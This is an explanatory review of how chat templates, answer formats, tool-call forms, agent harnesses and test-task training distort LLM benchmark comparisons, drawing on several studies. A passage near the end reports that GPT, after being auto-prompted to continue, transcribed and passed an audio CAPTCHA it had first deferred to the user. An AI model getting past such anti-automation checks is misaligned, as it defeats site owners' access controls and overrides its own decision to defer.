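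*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* reports much larger losses for some models. Adding the native chat template lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by only half a point, but LLaMA-3.2-3B fell from 20.5% to 2.5% and Qwen3-32B from 40.0% to 1.0%. A length limit probably accounts for much of this. The prompt asked for only a final answer in a box, and the test cut off every reply after 50 tokens, so a model that explained its reasoning first could run out of space. Even without the template, Qwen3-32B left 38.6% of its answers unboxed. On the hardest questions, raising the limit from 50 to 1,024 tokens increased its accuracy from 5.6% to 37.0%.

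The position of the worked example also seems to matter. In the runs that produced these losses, the user's message contained both the example and the new question. In another comparison in the same paper, the example was an earlier exchange in which the user asked for 1+1 and the assistant replied with a boxed 2. Qwen3-32B then scored 51.4% with its chat template, compared with 34.8% for the plain prompt, and almost every answer had a box. The wording and the program that checked the answers also differed, so position may not explain the whole improvement. But the model got both a score near zero and its best result with the same template, so "with the template" doesn't describe a test format precisely enough.

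Gemma 3 did better on some tasks with another model family's template than with its own. Celik and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned 12-billion-parameter version on two sets of tasks, using both its native chat format and the Alpaca format, a plain layout with headings such as "Response". On the eight tasks of TRACE-8, the average score was 0.31 with Alpaca and 0.21 with the native format, and Alpaca was at least as good on every task. On 19 dialogue tasks, the averages were almost equal, at 0.34 and 0.35, but results differed widely by type of task. The native format lowered scores by 0.4 to 0.8 on generation tasks and raised them by similar amounts on classification tasks.

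Gemma's native format did worst on TRACE-8 tasks that require structured output, such as code completion and multiple choice. Although the format matched Gemma's training, its chat template may encourage conversational replies, which automatic scoring penalises when the task calls for a bare label or a line of code.

Celik and colleagues chose Gemma for their main experiments because, without further training, it scored higher than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on all eight tasks. On ScienceQA, a multiple-choice test, Gemma scored 35%, Llama 9% and Qwen 7%. Llama and Qwen scored below chance, probably because they often answered in a form that the scorer did not accept. All the paper's experiments used the Alpaca format, so Gemma's lead may partly reflect how well each model performs with that format.

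### When a gain is only a format repair

If an untrained model starts in a format that does not suit it, training can raise its score without improving the skill that the benchmark is supposed to measure. Suppose researchers train and test a model in format f, but the untrained model would do better in format g. The reported gain then splits into two parts:

S(trained, f) − S(untrained, f) = [S(untrained, g) − S(untrained, f)] + [S(trained, f) − S(untrained, g)]

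The first bracket is the improvement that a better prompt would have produced without training. Only the second bracket compares the trained model with the untrained model's best known performance.

Reinforcement learning for mathematics is especially prone to this problem because the reward usually comes from a rule. A hypothetical model might solve 60% of its problems but put only a third of its answers in the required box. If boxing is independent of correctness, the reward starts at 20%. Correct answers outside the box get no reward, so training favours attempts that use it. Learning to box every answer would triple the reward to 60%, although the model would still solve the same number of problems.

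*Programs-of-Layers* found a case of format repair in a system that leaves the language model's weights unchanged. The paper re-examines a router, a small trained network that decides for each question which of the model's layers to skip or repeat. The router's developers had reported higher accuracy on mathematics. In the paper's reproduction, the router improved single-answer accuracy only for Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and the original prompt had broken the answer format of both.

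That prompt told models to format the answer strictly as `\boxed{ANSWER}`. Qwen3-8B copied the word ANSWER into the box in 43.8% of its replies, while Qwen2.5-3B almost never produced a box. Adding one trivial worked example, "What is 1+1?", fixed nearly all of these failures:

| Accuracy without the router (%) | Original prompt | With one worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.1 | 22.6 |
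| Qwen3-8B | 22.1 | 33.7 |

The router's gain disappeared with the repaired prompt. Under the original prompt, applying one fixed sequence of layers to every question had produced a larger gain than the router. We would expect this if the router was correcting a general formatting fault rather than finding the right computation for each question.

Repairing the prompt does not always make a baseline fair, because the model also needs enough tokens to finish its answer. On the four harder levels of the mathematics test, a fixed sequence of layers raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 6.6 to 17.8 points even with the worked example, by making the model answer before the 50-token limit. With a limit of 512 tokens, the unmodified model scored higher on every level than the modified one had at 50 tokens.

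### Changing only the form of a tool call

Agents depend on their format more heavily than question-answering models do, because a badly written tool call has no effect on the environment. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, trained agents with one way of writing calls and tested them with others. They used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as cleaning a knife and putting it in a drawer. A tool call for the same move can take three forms:

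```
Go(receptacle="drawer 1")
NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")
ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")
```

The second form only renames the tools and their arguments. The third also groups related tools, so 13 tools become 5. The prompt always describes the tools in the form the agent has to use, and the tasks stay the same.

Kim and colleagues also built three harnesses. The plain one gives each tool a one-line description and returns only what the agent observes. The middle one adds a list of the tools that would work at that moment. The rich one also explains when each tool works and how it interacts with others, and it reports what the agent is carrying.

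They trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, always with the original calls, and tested them on 274 tasks. The results for the larger model with GRPO were:

| Success rate (%) | Original calls | Renamed calls | Grouped calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harness, untrained | 7.4 | 7.9 | 13.5 |
| Plain harness, trained | 55.6 | 54.3 | 2.7 |
| Rich harness, untrained | 29.0 | 26.3 | 35.8 |
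| Rich harness, trained | 77.9 | 74.8 | 53.0 |

With the plain harness, training raised the agent's score by 48.2 points when it used the original calls but lowered it by 10.8 when it used the grouped ones. The untrained model did better with the grouped calls than with the original ones, so the grouped form is not harder in itself. With the rich harness, training still helped when the agent used the grouped calls, but the gain shrank from 48.9 points to 17.2.

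The larger model performed well with the renamed calls, but the smaller one did not. After training in the plain harness, the 3-billion-parameter model succeeded on 56.0% of tasks with the original calls, 19.7% with the renamed ones and 5.2% with the grouped ones. It would have scored 5.4% with the grouped calls without any training, so training did not improve its score with them.

Kim and colleagues examined the failed calls of a 7-billion-parameter agent they had trained in the plain harness with GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also assigns credit to individual steps. When the grouped form was required, 81.2% of the agent's calls had an invalid format. It wrote `GoTo("countertop 1")` and `GoToLocation("shelf 1")`, which match neither the calls from training nor those in the prompt. The intended moves are obvious to a reader, but the environment rejects the calls. The agent may therefore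 retain some knowledge of how to do the tasks even when its calls are invalid.

With GiGPO and the rich harness, the agent wrote 95.7% of its grouped calls in a valid format, although about a third of the valid calls were impossible at that moment. Its success rate fell from 86.9% to 69.6%. Training with the rich harness may transfer better because the long tool descriptions contain information that helps with the task, so training rewards the agent for using them. In the plain harness, an agent can do well by memorising the names of 13 tools.

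But a more informative harness did not always transfer better. After GRPO training, agents trained in the middle harness had a success rate of 63.6% with grouped calls, compared with 53.0% for those trained in the rich harness. With GiGPO, the middle harness's rate was only 37.8%. The training method therefore affects how closely the skill becomes tied to the call format. Kim and colleagues found a similar weakness on a shopping benchmark, where the success rate of an agent trained with GiGPO in a plain harness fell from 54.7% to 33.5% when the calls changed. Both models are small by current standards, so frontier agents may not show drops of the same size.

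### Adding a better harness after training

Teams often improve an agent's harness after its model has finished training. Kim and colleagues tested whether this works as well as training with the better harness from the start. They took the models trained in the plain harness, kept the original call format, and supplied the extra information only at test time.

After the 7-billion-parameter model was trained with GRPO in the plain harness, switching it to the rich harness made almost no difference. Its success rate was 55.6% in the plain harness and 55.4% in the rich one. Before any training, the same switch had raised the success rate by 21.6 points. The extra information could still help, since the model trained in the rich harness throughout had a success rate of 77.9%.

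Almost 10 points of that 22.5-point gap come from one type of task, examining an object under a lamp, which makes up 31 of the tasks in the test set. The model trained in the plain harness never succeeded at these tasks, whichever harness it had at test time, while the model trained in the rich harness succeeded 86% of the time.

The gap between adding the rich harness late and training with it was smaller in other cases. It was 10.1 points for the 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO, 14.5 for the same model with GiGPO, and 4.7 for the larger model with GiGPO. Training the smaller GiGPO model in the rich harness for a further 20% of the original training budget raised its score from 67.6% to 75.9%, which was still 6.2 points below the version trained in the rich harness from the beginning.

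These results complicate comparisons between models in a shared harness, even a carefully designed one. Useful information in the harness, such as a list of valid tools, can raise one model's score by 20 points and leave another's unchanged. Which model benefits depends partly on what each was trained on.

### Coding agents

The ALFWorld harnesses were built for an experiment, but the same issue arises with software that programmers use. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training a model inside an existing harness without rewriting the harness. A proxy between the harness and the model records the exact tokens that pass between them and turns them into training data.

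They started four separate training runs from the same Qwen3.5-4B model, each in a different coding harness. Training used GRPO on 293 software tasks. They then tested each resulting model in its training harness on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues:

| Issues resolved (%) | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8 | 26.4 | 22.6 |
| Claude Code | 29.8 | 34.6 | 4.8 |
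| Qwen Code | 34.6 | 35.2 | 0.6 |
| Pi | 34.2 | 40.4 | 6.2 |

The gain was largest in Codex, OpenAI's harness, and smallest in Qwen Code, made by the model's developer. The 0.6-point difference in Qwen Code amounts to three issues and could easily be chance. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain in Codex to its way of calling tools, managing context and submitting code changes, which Qwen had not learned.

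Separating format repair from other improvement supports their explanation. Training in Codex raised the share of issues the model resolved there by 22.6 points, to 26.4%. The untrained model had already resolved 34.6% in Qwen Code, so the whole gain is within what it could already do in another harness. This does not prove that the model learned only the Codex format, because the harnesses may differ in how much they help any model, and Xu and colleagues did not test the Codex-trained model elsewhere. After training in Pi, the model scored 5.8 points higher there than the untrained model had in any of the four harnesses, so training may also have taught it something about coding, or just how to use Pi well.

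Training reward can overstate improvement even more. In Claude Code, the average reward rose from 28.8% over the first ten training steps to 67.0% over the last ten, but the benchmark score rose by only 4.8 points. Both were measured in the same harness, so format cannot explain the difference between the two gains.

Le and colleagues ran the transfer test that is missing from *Polar*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, then trained it with reinforcement learning on a fixed collection of 5,543 attempts at 183 tasks. The attempts came from four harnesses: Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent. Afterwards, they tested the model on SWE-Bench Verified in the same four harnesses and in a minimal fifth one that they had left out of training.

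Le and colleagues also compared two ways of calculating the advantage. Suppose four attempts at a task succeed in one harness and four fail in another. If each harness forms its own group, all the rewards within a group are equal, so every advantage is zero. If all eight attempts form one group, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the successful attempts get an advantage of about +1 and the failures about −1. Pooling the attempts extracts more signal from the same data, but some of that signal reflects which harness made the task easier. From an attempt's advantage alone, Le and colleagues could identify its harness 4.5 percentage points more often than in a control with shuffled labels. With separate groups, their accuracy was no higher than the control's.

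The choice between the two methods made little difference to the results. Reinforcement learning raised the average success rate in the four training harnesses above the fine-tuned model's by 0.48 points with separate groups and 0.77 with pooling. Even the pooled gain is uncertain, since its 99% confidence interval ran from −0.21 to 1.75. Success rates varied more between harnesses than between models. Averaged over the six model versions, they ranged from 2.14% in Aider to 9.27% in OpenHands, a spread of 7.13 points, while the model versions' averages over harnesses differed by at most 0.91 points.

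The models' actions followed the same pattern. Within one harness, a model searched, edited and ran tests about as often after pooled reinforcement learning as before it. Moving the same model to another harness changed those frequencies much more.

In the fifth harness, the estimated gains were −0.03 points with separate groups and 0.13 with pooling, and both confidence intervals included zero. Le and colleagues caution that the intervals also allow for modest gains or losses. Their training was probably weak, since it replayed a fixed set of attempts instead of generating new ones as the model changed. They tried refreshing the attempts once, halfway through, and found no significant improvement. Gains were less than one point in the harnesses used for training, so the experiment had little chance of detecting any carryover to a new one.

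## Are newer models better, or more practised at multiple choice?

Base models from late 2023 onwards scored much higher on MMLU than older models trained with the same amount of computation. Most of that lead probably came from practice with lettered questions. The lead disappeared when researchers switched to cloze evaluation or gave every model the same multiple-choice training before the test. Extra training also closed an even larger gap in mathematics, but there it is harder to tell practice from skill.

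In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about test tasks when training a model. This differs from contamination, where the test questions end up in the training data. A model trained on thousands of other multiple-choice questions has trained on MMLU's task, even if its training data included no MMLU questions. Dominguez-Olmedo et al. consider the practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but argue that it distorts comparisons between models because developers do it to different degrees.

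### Comparing models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They included only models whose technical reports do not mention fine-tuning and whose number of training tokens is known. They needed that number to estimate pretraining compute, the amount of arithmetic that went into training:

C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

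By this formula, training Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Training the much smaller Llama 3 8B took nearly as many, 7.2 × 10²³, because Meta used 15 trillion tokens.

"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" splits the models at November 2023 because technical reports began to describe training on the test task around then. The developers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo mixed instruction data into pretraining. Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's pretraining data to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking how they affected benchmark scores.

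To compare the two groups at equal compute, they fitted this regression:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is a model's accuracy, C is its compute, r is the accuracy of guessing (25% on MMLU) and ε is noise. Below the threshold c, extra compute doesn't change accuracy. Above it, accuracy rises by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. If a newer and an older model have the same compute, everything except θ and the noise cancels when we subtract their accuracies, so θ is the newer models' average lead. The formula assumes that this lead is the same at every level of compute.

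Newer models led by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, and both leads were statistically significant. The significance tests treated each model family as one group. This matters because eight of the 20 models from 2024 are Qwen models, which are not independent examples of what developers of newer models do.

Comparing models at equal compute leaves out some real progress. A newer model may be better because its developer used more compute to train it. It may also be cheaper to use. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B closely matches the performance of Llama 2 70B with about a ninth of the parameters.

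### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the problem to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, but the organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. Outsiders can't reliably detect what developers trained a model on, so the researchers similarly propose giving every model the same preparation.

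Each model trained on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks to prepare for MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics examples to prepare for GSM8K. It went through the data three times. Even the mathematics data contained only 200 million tokens, whereas many of these models were pretrained on trillions.

The gap between newer and older models then shrank to half a point on both benchmarks, and neither difference was significant. Older models gained much more from the training, and many of them had been guessing before it. The first row of the table gives this result, and the other rows give variations on it:

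| Size of the gap at equal compute (points) | MMLU before | MMLU after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older base models | 7.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older base models with and without task training | 8.6 | 0.6 | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older instruction-tuned or chat models | 6.3 | 0.1 | 15.4 | 2.7 |
| Base models trained on English and Chinese, and mainly on English | 9.2 | 0.9 | 12.5 | 1.1 |

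The second row comes from an experiment in which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues created the gap themselves. They fine-tuned the larger models from before November 2023 on the task data for a single pass. The fine-tuned versions led the originals by slightly more than newer models had led older ones. Training both groups further removed this lead too.

They also trained a classifier to tell newer models from older ones using only compute and accuracy. It was right 64.6% of the time on MMLU and 73.9% on GSM8K. After they fine-tuned the older models on 64,000 examples, the figures fell to 52.2% and 52.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

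These experiments show that the adjustment can remove an advantage that came from task training. It should also leave other advantages intact. Adjusted scores still rise steadily with compute, so the adjustment does not make all models equal. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), a later form of the adjustment removed nearly all of the 27-point average lead that fine-tuned models had over their base model, but a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs kept an advantage.

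But the same training may not suit every model equally well. At the standard learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and several other models got worse, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues lowered the rate for them. To check that their settings did not favour older models, they also tried five learning rates on MMLU and gave each newer model its best one. Older models had led by half a point after the adjustment, but using these rates put newer models ahead by the same amount.

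### Changing the format instead

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could also make the gap appear and disappear without training any models. Evaluators usually test ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag by cloze. HellaSwag asks which of four endings best continues a short description of an everyday scene. They tested all the models on both benchmarks by cloze, then in MMLU's lettered format, and finally in the lettered format after the multiple-choice training:

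| Size of the gap at equal compute (points) | Cloze | Lettered | Lettered, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Only the gaps in the middle column were significant. MMLU, which normally uses letters, showed the same pattern in reverse. Its gap was 6.8 points with letters and 0.8 with cloze.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that memorised test questions probably did not give newer models their lead, because a model that had memorised the answers should have had an advantage in the cloze format too. The argument is good, but it doesn't rule out contamination completely, because a model could have memorised a question together with the letter of its answer.

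In terms of the earlier decomposition, model and format interact strongly here. We can't determine from the algebra alone which gap is right. The lettered format might exaggerate the newer models' advantage, or cloze might hide it.

Knowing the relevant fact should raise a model's cloze score, while practice at choosing letters should make little difference. But the cloze format doesn't test whether a model can compare the options, and the score also depends on how an answer is worded. Gu and colleagues give the example of "Whirlpool bath", which models are much less likely to produce than "Bathtub".

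How much cloze misses depends on the benchmark. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families without worked examples:

| Average accuracy (%) | Lettered | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 41.5 |
| MMLU | 63.6 | 40.1 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4 | 70.8 |

Questions such as "Which of the following is...?" often make little sense without the options, which puts cloze at a disadvantage on ARC-Challenge and MMLU. In HellaSwag, the task is to continue a text, which is close to what models learn in pretraining.

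So the lack of a gap between newer and older models on ARC-Challenge may partly reflect a cloze format that is too insensitive to show one. Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B had almost equal cloze scores on that benchmark, although Llama3-8B used more than four times as much training compute, according to the compute formula. This objection applies much less to HellaSwag, because cloze is the format in which models do well there, and newer and older models still differed by only 1.2 points. Most of the 11.4-point gap with lettered answers therefore probably came from differences in how well the models handled that format.

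Lettered questions also seem to require a separate skill that models learn later in pretraining, as they did for OLMo-7B-0424. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), a model could complete factual statements after 70,000 training steps, but it needed 99,000 to answer multiple-choice questions and 868,000 to answer negated ones. But completion tests also missed some knowledge that the model could show in other ways. When a fact had first appeared in another kind of task, the model also showed it in multiple choice by the expected step in 72.3% of cases, but in completion in only 31.9%.

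The MMLU evidence is consistent with newer models being better at answering lettered questions without knowing much more per unit of compute. They may also have become better at weighing alternatives, which is useful outside tests, but that improvement would not show up in either cloze or the adjusted scores.

### Practice or skill?

GSM8K has no lettered options, so practice at multiple choice doesn't explain its 19.1-point gap. The adjustment used 600,000 mathematics examples, which could teach a model both to solve word problems and to present its solutions in the expected way.

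One clue is how much training the older models needed. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated the threshold c at several points during fine-tuning. Expressed as compute, it marks the scale at which models begin to do better than guessing:

| Training examples | Threshold on MMLU (operations) | Threshold on GSM8K (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 2.2 × 10²² |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 9.1 × 10²¹ |
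| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 4.2 × 10²¹ |
| 320,000 | not reported | 1.3 × 10²¹ |

On MMLU, the threshold fell by a factor of 12 over the first 16,000 examples, then roughly halved by 64,000. On GSM8K, it fell by a factor of only 2.4 over the first 16,000 and was still falling quickly between 64,000 and 320,000. A model should not need hundreds of thousands of examples to learn how to lay out an answer, especially when the test prompt already contains five. So the later gains on GSM8K look more like growing skill, while the quick gains on MMLU look more like learning a format.

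These thresholds also matter for research on emergent abilities, which seem to be absent in small models and appear abruptly in larger ones. With more task training, smaller models began to beat chance, and accuracy rose more gradually with scale. On MMLU, a straight line relating accuracy to log compute explained 63% of the variation between older models before task training and 95% after training on 64,000 examples. Some of the apparent suddenness arose because models had too little training on the task for their scores to reflect their abilities.

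The gain may also be specific to one format, as it was for the agents that learned one form of tool call. *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that training small models to answer an inference task in one output format raised their accuracy by 41 to 46 points in that format but hardly at all in three others. Testing the adjusted models in several formats would help show how much of the GSM8K gain is general.

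Another way to separate format from skill is to limit the topics used in training. *How2Everything* (2026), which tests how well models write how-to instructions, does this and also applies the same post-training to stronger and weaker versions of a base model. If training mostly teaches a format, it should help across topics and help weaker versions too. The paper found that format alone could not explain the gains from training. A similar test for GSM8K might train models on problems about money and test them on problems about speed.

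### The causal assumptions

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that newer models scored higher because they had trained more on the test task. Nobody outside the companies can directly observe how much of this training most models received, so the argument needs a causal model. Leaving out the noise and constants, they assume

T = f(C) + φN

A = g(C) + ψN + γT

Here T is the amount of test-task training, and f and g are functions of compute. In this model, the newer models' lead at equal compute is ψ + γφ before the adjustment, where γφ comes from extra task training and ψ from everything else. If the adjustment gives every model the same T, only ψ remains.

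The estimates of γφ and ψ were 7.1 and −0.4 points for MMLU, and 16.8 and 0.0 points for GSM8K. The standard error of ψ was 0.9 points for MMLU and 3.2 for GSM8K, which gives 95% intervals of about −2.2 to 1.4 and −6.3 to 6.3. So even if every assumption holds, the GSM8K data are compatible with a real improvement of up to six points from other causes.

The adjustment makes T equal only if it includes so much training that earlier practice no longer matters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite older models catching up as some evidence for this. But older models would also catch up if fine-tuning taught them skills that newer models had already learned in other ways. The causal model also assumes that fine-tuning after pretraining works much like task data during pretraining. The classifier's failure to tell the groups apart gives this some support.

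The equations also treat the two causes as separate amounts that add up, which is questionable for mathematics. Suppose newer models learned more mathematics from better pretraining data, and fine-tuning taught older models the same things. The gap would close, and the analysis would attribute the whole gap to task training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that some "higher quality" pretraining datasets may work well mainly because they contain more test-task data. But data that teaches a model to solve mathematics problems is arguably better data, so the interpretation of the GSM8K result depends heavily on what counts as practice.

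Moving the cutoff to September 2023 or January 2024 gave similar results, with gaps of no more than 1.4 points after adjustment. Splitting the models by training language also gave similar results. These checks make it unlikely that the result depends on one particular cutoff. But a model's date is also a proxy for everything else that changed around late 2023, and the checks can't separate the effects of those changes.

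### Where a gap remained

The adjustment worked less well on some harder benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reused the models they had already fine-tuned, without adding training data for the new tests:

| Size of the gap at equal compute (points) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR (multistep reasoning) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU Pro (ten options per question) | 3.6 | 2.4 |
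| MATH Level 5 (difficult mathematics) | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The gaps on MMLU Pro and MATH Level 5 remained significant. On MMLU Pro, one possible reason is that most of the multiple-choice training questions had four options, so the models had little practice with letters beyond D. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues randomly removed six wrong options from every question, the adjusted gap fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. On MATH Level 5, the reason may be that the questions use much more mathematical notation than the training examples did. But these tests can't rule out that newer models are simply better at these harder tasks.

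The adjustment changes rankings as well as averages. It moved the 56 models by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K, with maximum shifts of 16 and 21. It also requires a lot of computing time, as fine-tuning all the models took about 10,000 hours on H100 graphics processors. For many tasks, an evaluator may not have enough training data.

The newest of these models date from June 2024, and developers have since put more effort into benchmark performance during post-training. Current models may all have had so much practice with lettered answer choices that more practice would make little difference, so the 7.3-point gap on MMLU should not be used to correct their scores.

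## Does the choice of agent harness change which model wins?

The choice of harness can decide which of two leading models scores higher on an agent benchmark. In a 2026 comparison on the same 63 tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved five more than GPT-6 Astra in one harness and 19 fewer in another. Some of these differences probably come from how well the harness's tools suit a model's usual behavior. Others come from software defaults, such as a missing time limit, that may be unrelated to training. Changing the harness seems much less likely to put a weak model ahead of a far stronger one.

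### Claude and GPT in four harnesses

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, paired five models with four harnesses: OpenHands, PI, DeepSeek Harness and openJiuwen. Because openJiuwen is a framework rather than a finished agent, they built a coding agent from its parts. They also ran Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex, the native harnesses of Anthropic and OpenAI. They tested each pairing on three benchmarks, for a total of 66 configurations. TUA-Bench has 120 tasks in general terminal use, ALE-CLI has 99 tasks from professional workflows, and their subset of Terminal-Bench 4 has 63 hard command-line tasks.

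The largest reversal came on Terminal-Bench 4, where an agent either solves a task or gets nothing:

| Terminal-Bench 4 | Claude Opus 5 (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) | Claude's lead (points) | Interaction's part of the lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1 | 49.2 | +7.9 | +21.0 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3 | 54.0 | −12.7 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9 | 52.4 | −17.5 | −4.4 |
| PI | 30.2 | 60.3 | −30.2 | −17.1 |
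| Average | 40.9 | 54.0 | −13.1 | 0 |

The last column applies the earlier decomposition by subtracting Claude's average lead of −13.1 points from its lead in each harness. In OpenHands, the interaction adds 21.0 points, which turns Claude's average deficit into a lead. Moving both models from OpenHands to PI changes the gap by 38.1 points, or 24 of the 63 tasks.

Li and colleagues counted only one run per task and did not measure how much scores vary between runs. If we treat the scores as independent, the gap between two models on 63 tasks has a standard error of about 9 points. Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could easily be chance, but its 19-task deficit in PI almost certainly is not. The gap shifts by 38 points between the two harnesses, which is about three times the standard error of that shift. The evidence that the harness changes the gap is therefore much better than the evidence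 that Claude is the stronger model in OpenHands.

The other two benchmarks make chance a less likely explanation for the shift. On all three benchmarks, Claude did best relative to GPT in OpenHands, then in openJiuwen, then in DeepSeek Harness, and worst in PI. Three random orderings of four harnesses would all match only once in 576 times. The shifts on the other two benchmarks were smaller, though. From OpenHands to PI, the gap between Claude and GPT moved by 11.4 points on TUA-Bench and 7.5 on ALE-CLI.

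Among the five models on Terminal-Bench 4, Claude came first in OpenHands and third in both DeepSeek Harness and PI, behind GPT and GLM-5.3. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro came fourth and fifth in every shared harness. Whether GPT or Claude costs less also depends on the harness. In OpenHands, GPT cost $5.40 per task and Claude $12.93, but in DeepSeek Harness, GPT cost $19.94 and Claude $17.82.

The harnesses differ in much more than their tools. Li and colleagues left retries, turn limits and context management at each harness's defaults, and "high" reasoning effort may not produce the same amount of thinking in every harness. They also raised OpenHands' context and output limits, because its defaults would have capped output at 16,000 tokens. The comparison is therefore between whole packages, and readers cannot tell from the scores alone which part of a package made the difference.

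### Why the runs failed

Records of individual runs give some idea of the causes. Li and colleagues took ten pairs of Terminal-Bench 4 runs in which the same model attempted the same task in OpenHands and in PI, and coded every sign of failure that the model could have acted on. Of the responses to these 192 signs, the models began 180 on their own initiative. Diagnosing the fault or writing a targeted fix resolved the problem in 116 of 133 cases. In most cases, the outcome depended on whether the harness reported the failure in a form the model could use.

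Kimi K3 had the clearest trouble with tools. In OpenHands, it repeatedly sent edit calls without the required content. OpenHands ends a run when an agent keeps repeating a failing action, and this rule ended 55 runs, 48 of them because of Kimi's malformed edits. Only one of the 55 scored above zero. On a task to repair a payments pipeline, Kimi finished its design but then sent the same malformed edit four times, so OpenHands stopped the run before Kimi had written any code. The same design passed in both PI and openJiuwen.

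PI's main fault was that its shell has no default timeout, so a command that never finishes blocks the agent until the task runs out of time. This happened in 34 runs on Terminal-Bench 4 and TUA-Bench. In one of them, Kimi launched a script in the image editor GIMP without the command to quit. PI returned nothing, and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline with no output file. Kimi made the same mistake in openJiuwen, whose shell stopped waiting after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then worked out what was wrong and passed the task after 11 minutes, partly through luck, because it found that the script had already saved the image.

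Kimi's malformed edits look most like a format mismatch in these records. The same model avoided the error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. Similarly, the household agents that Kim and colleagues trained kept writing invalid calls when the call format changed. But Kim and colleagues controlled the training format, whereas Li and colleagues did not train any models, so Li and colleagues cannot show that Kimi's training used tools more like openJiuwen's. The rule for stuck runs also made the error far more damaging. With a clearer error message or a few more attempts, Kimi might have corrected the call.

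The missing timeout is a harness default, and any model can lose a run to it. Its effect still depends on the model, because models differ in how often they set their own time limits. GPT set one on 56–67% of its shell calls in PI, and it got its best scores there on two of the three benchmarks. A model that rarely sets limits would lose many more runs. Perhaps GPT learned this habit in a similarly bare shell, or perhaps it would often set limits in any shell, but the scores would be the same either way.

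Other differences have even less to do with the format used in training. PI ends a run when the model's turn hits the output limit, while openJiuwen prompts the model to continue. openJiuwen resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them scored above zero. On TUA-Bench and Terminal-Bench 4, Li and colleagues' version of openJiuwen also showed the model how much time it had left. Connection errors with the model provider cut turns short in 25 of Kimi's 62 PI runs on Terminal-Bench 4, and Li and colleagues scored these runs as failures.

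A harness can raise a score by overriding a model's reasonable decision. On one TUA-Bench task, GPT encountered a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors, and asked the user to complete it. In PI and DeepSeek Harness, the run then ended with a score of zero. openJiuwen automatically sent a message telling GPT to continue, and GPT transcribed the audio version of the CAPTCHA, passed it and earned full marks.

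These mechanisms explain Kimi's and GPT's results better than Claude's. Claude solved 17 fewer tasks in PI than in OpenHands but cost more per task ($20.28 compared with $12.93), so it does not seem to have just stopped early. Li and colleagues do not identify a cause specific to Claude, so its drop might come from unfamiliar tools, PI's defaults or both.

### Do models do best in their own developer's harness?

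If developers train models in the harnesses they ship, format match predicts that a model should do especially well in its native harness. The results for Claude fit this fairly well, but the results for GPT do not. The table compares each native score with the model's average and best scores in the four shared harnesses:

| Native score minus shared score (points) | Claude Code, average | Claude Code, best | Codex, average | Codex, best |
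|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench | +7.0 | +3.5 | −0.6 | −2.7 |
| ALE-CLI | +4.8 | +1.1 | +1.8 | −2.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | +8.3 | −7.9 | +1.6 | −4.8 |

Claude Code was Claude's best harness on two of the three benchmarks and its second-best on Terminal-Bench 4. Codex was never GPT's best. Comparing either one with the best shared harness is a hard test, because the highest of four noisy scores is partly due to luck. Comparing with the average of the four shared harnesses avoids this problem. Claude scored 5 to 8 points above its average when run in Claude Code, while GPT's scores in Codex were close to its average.

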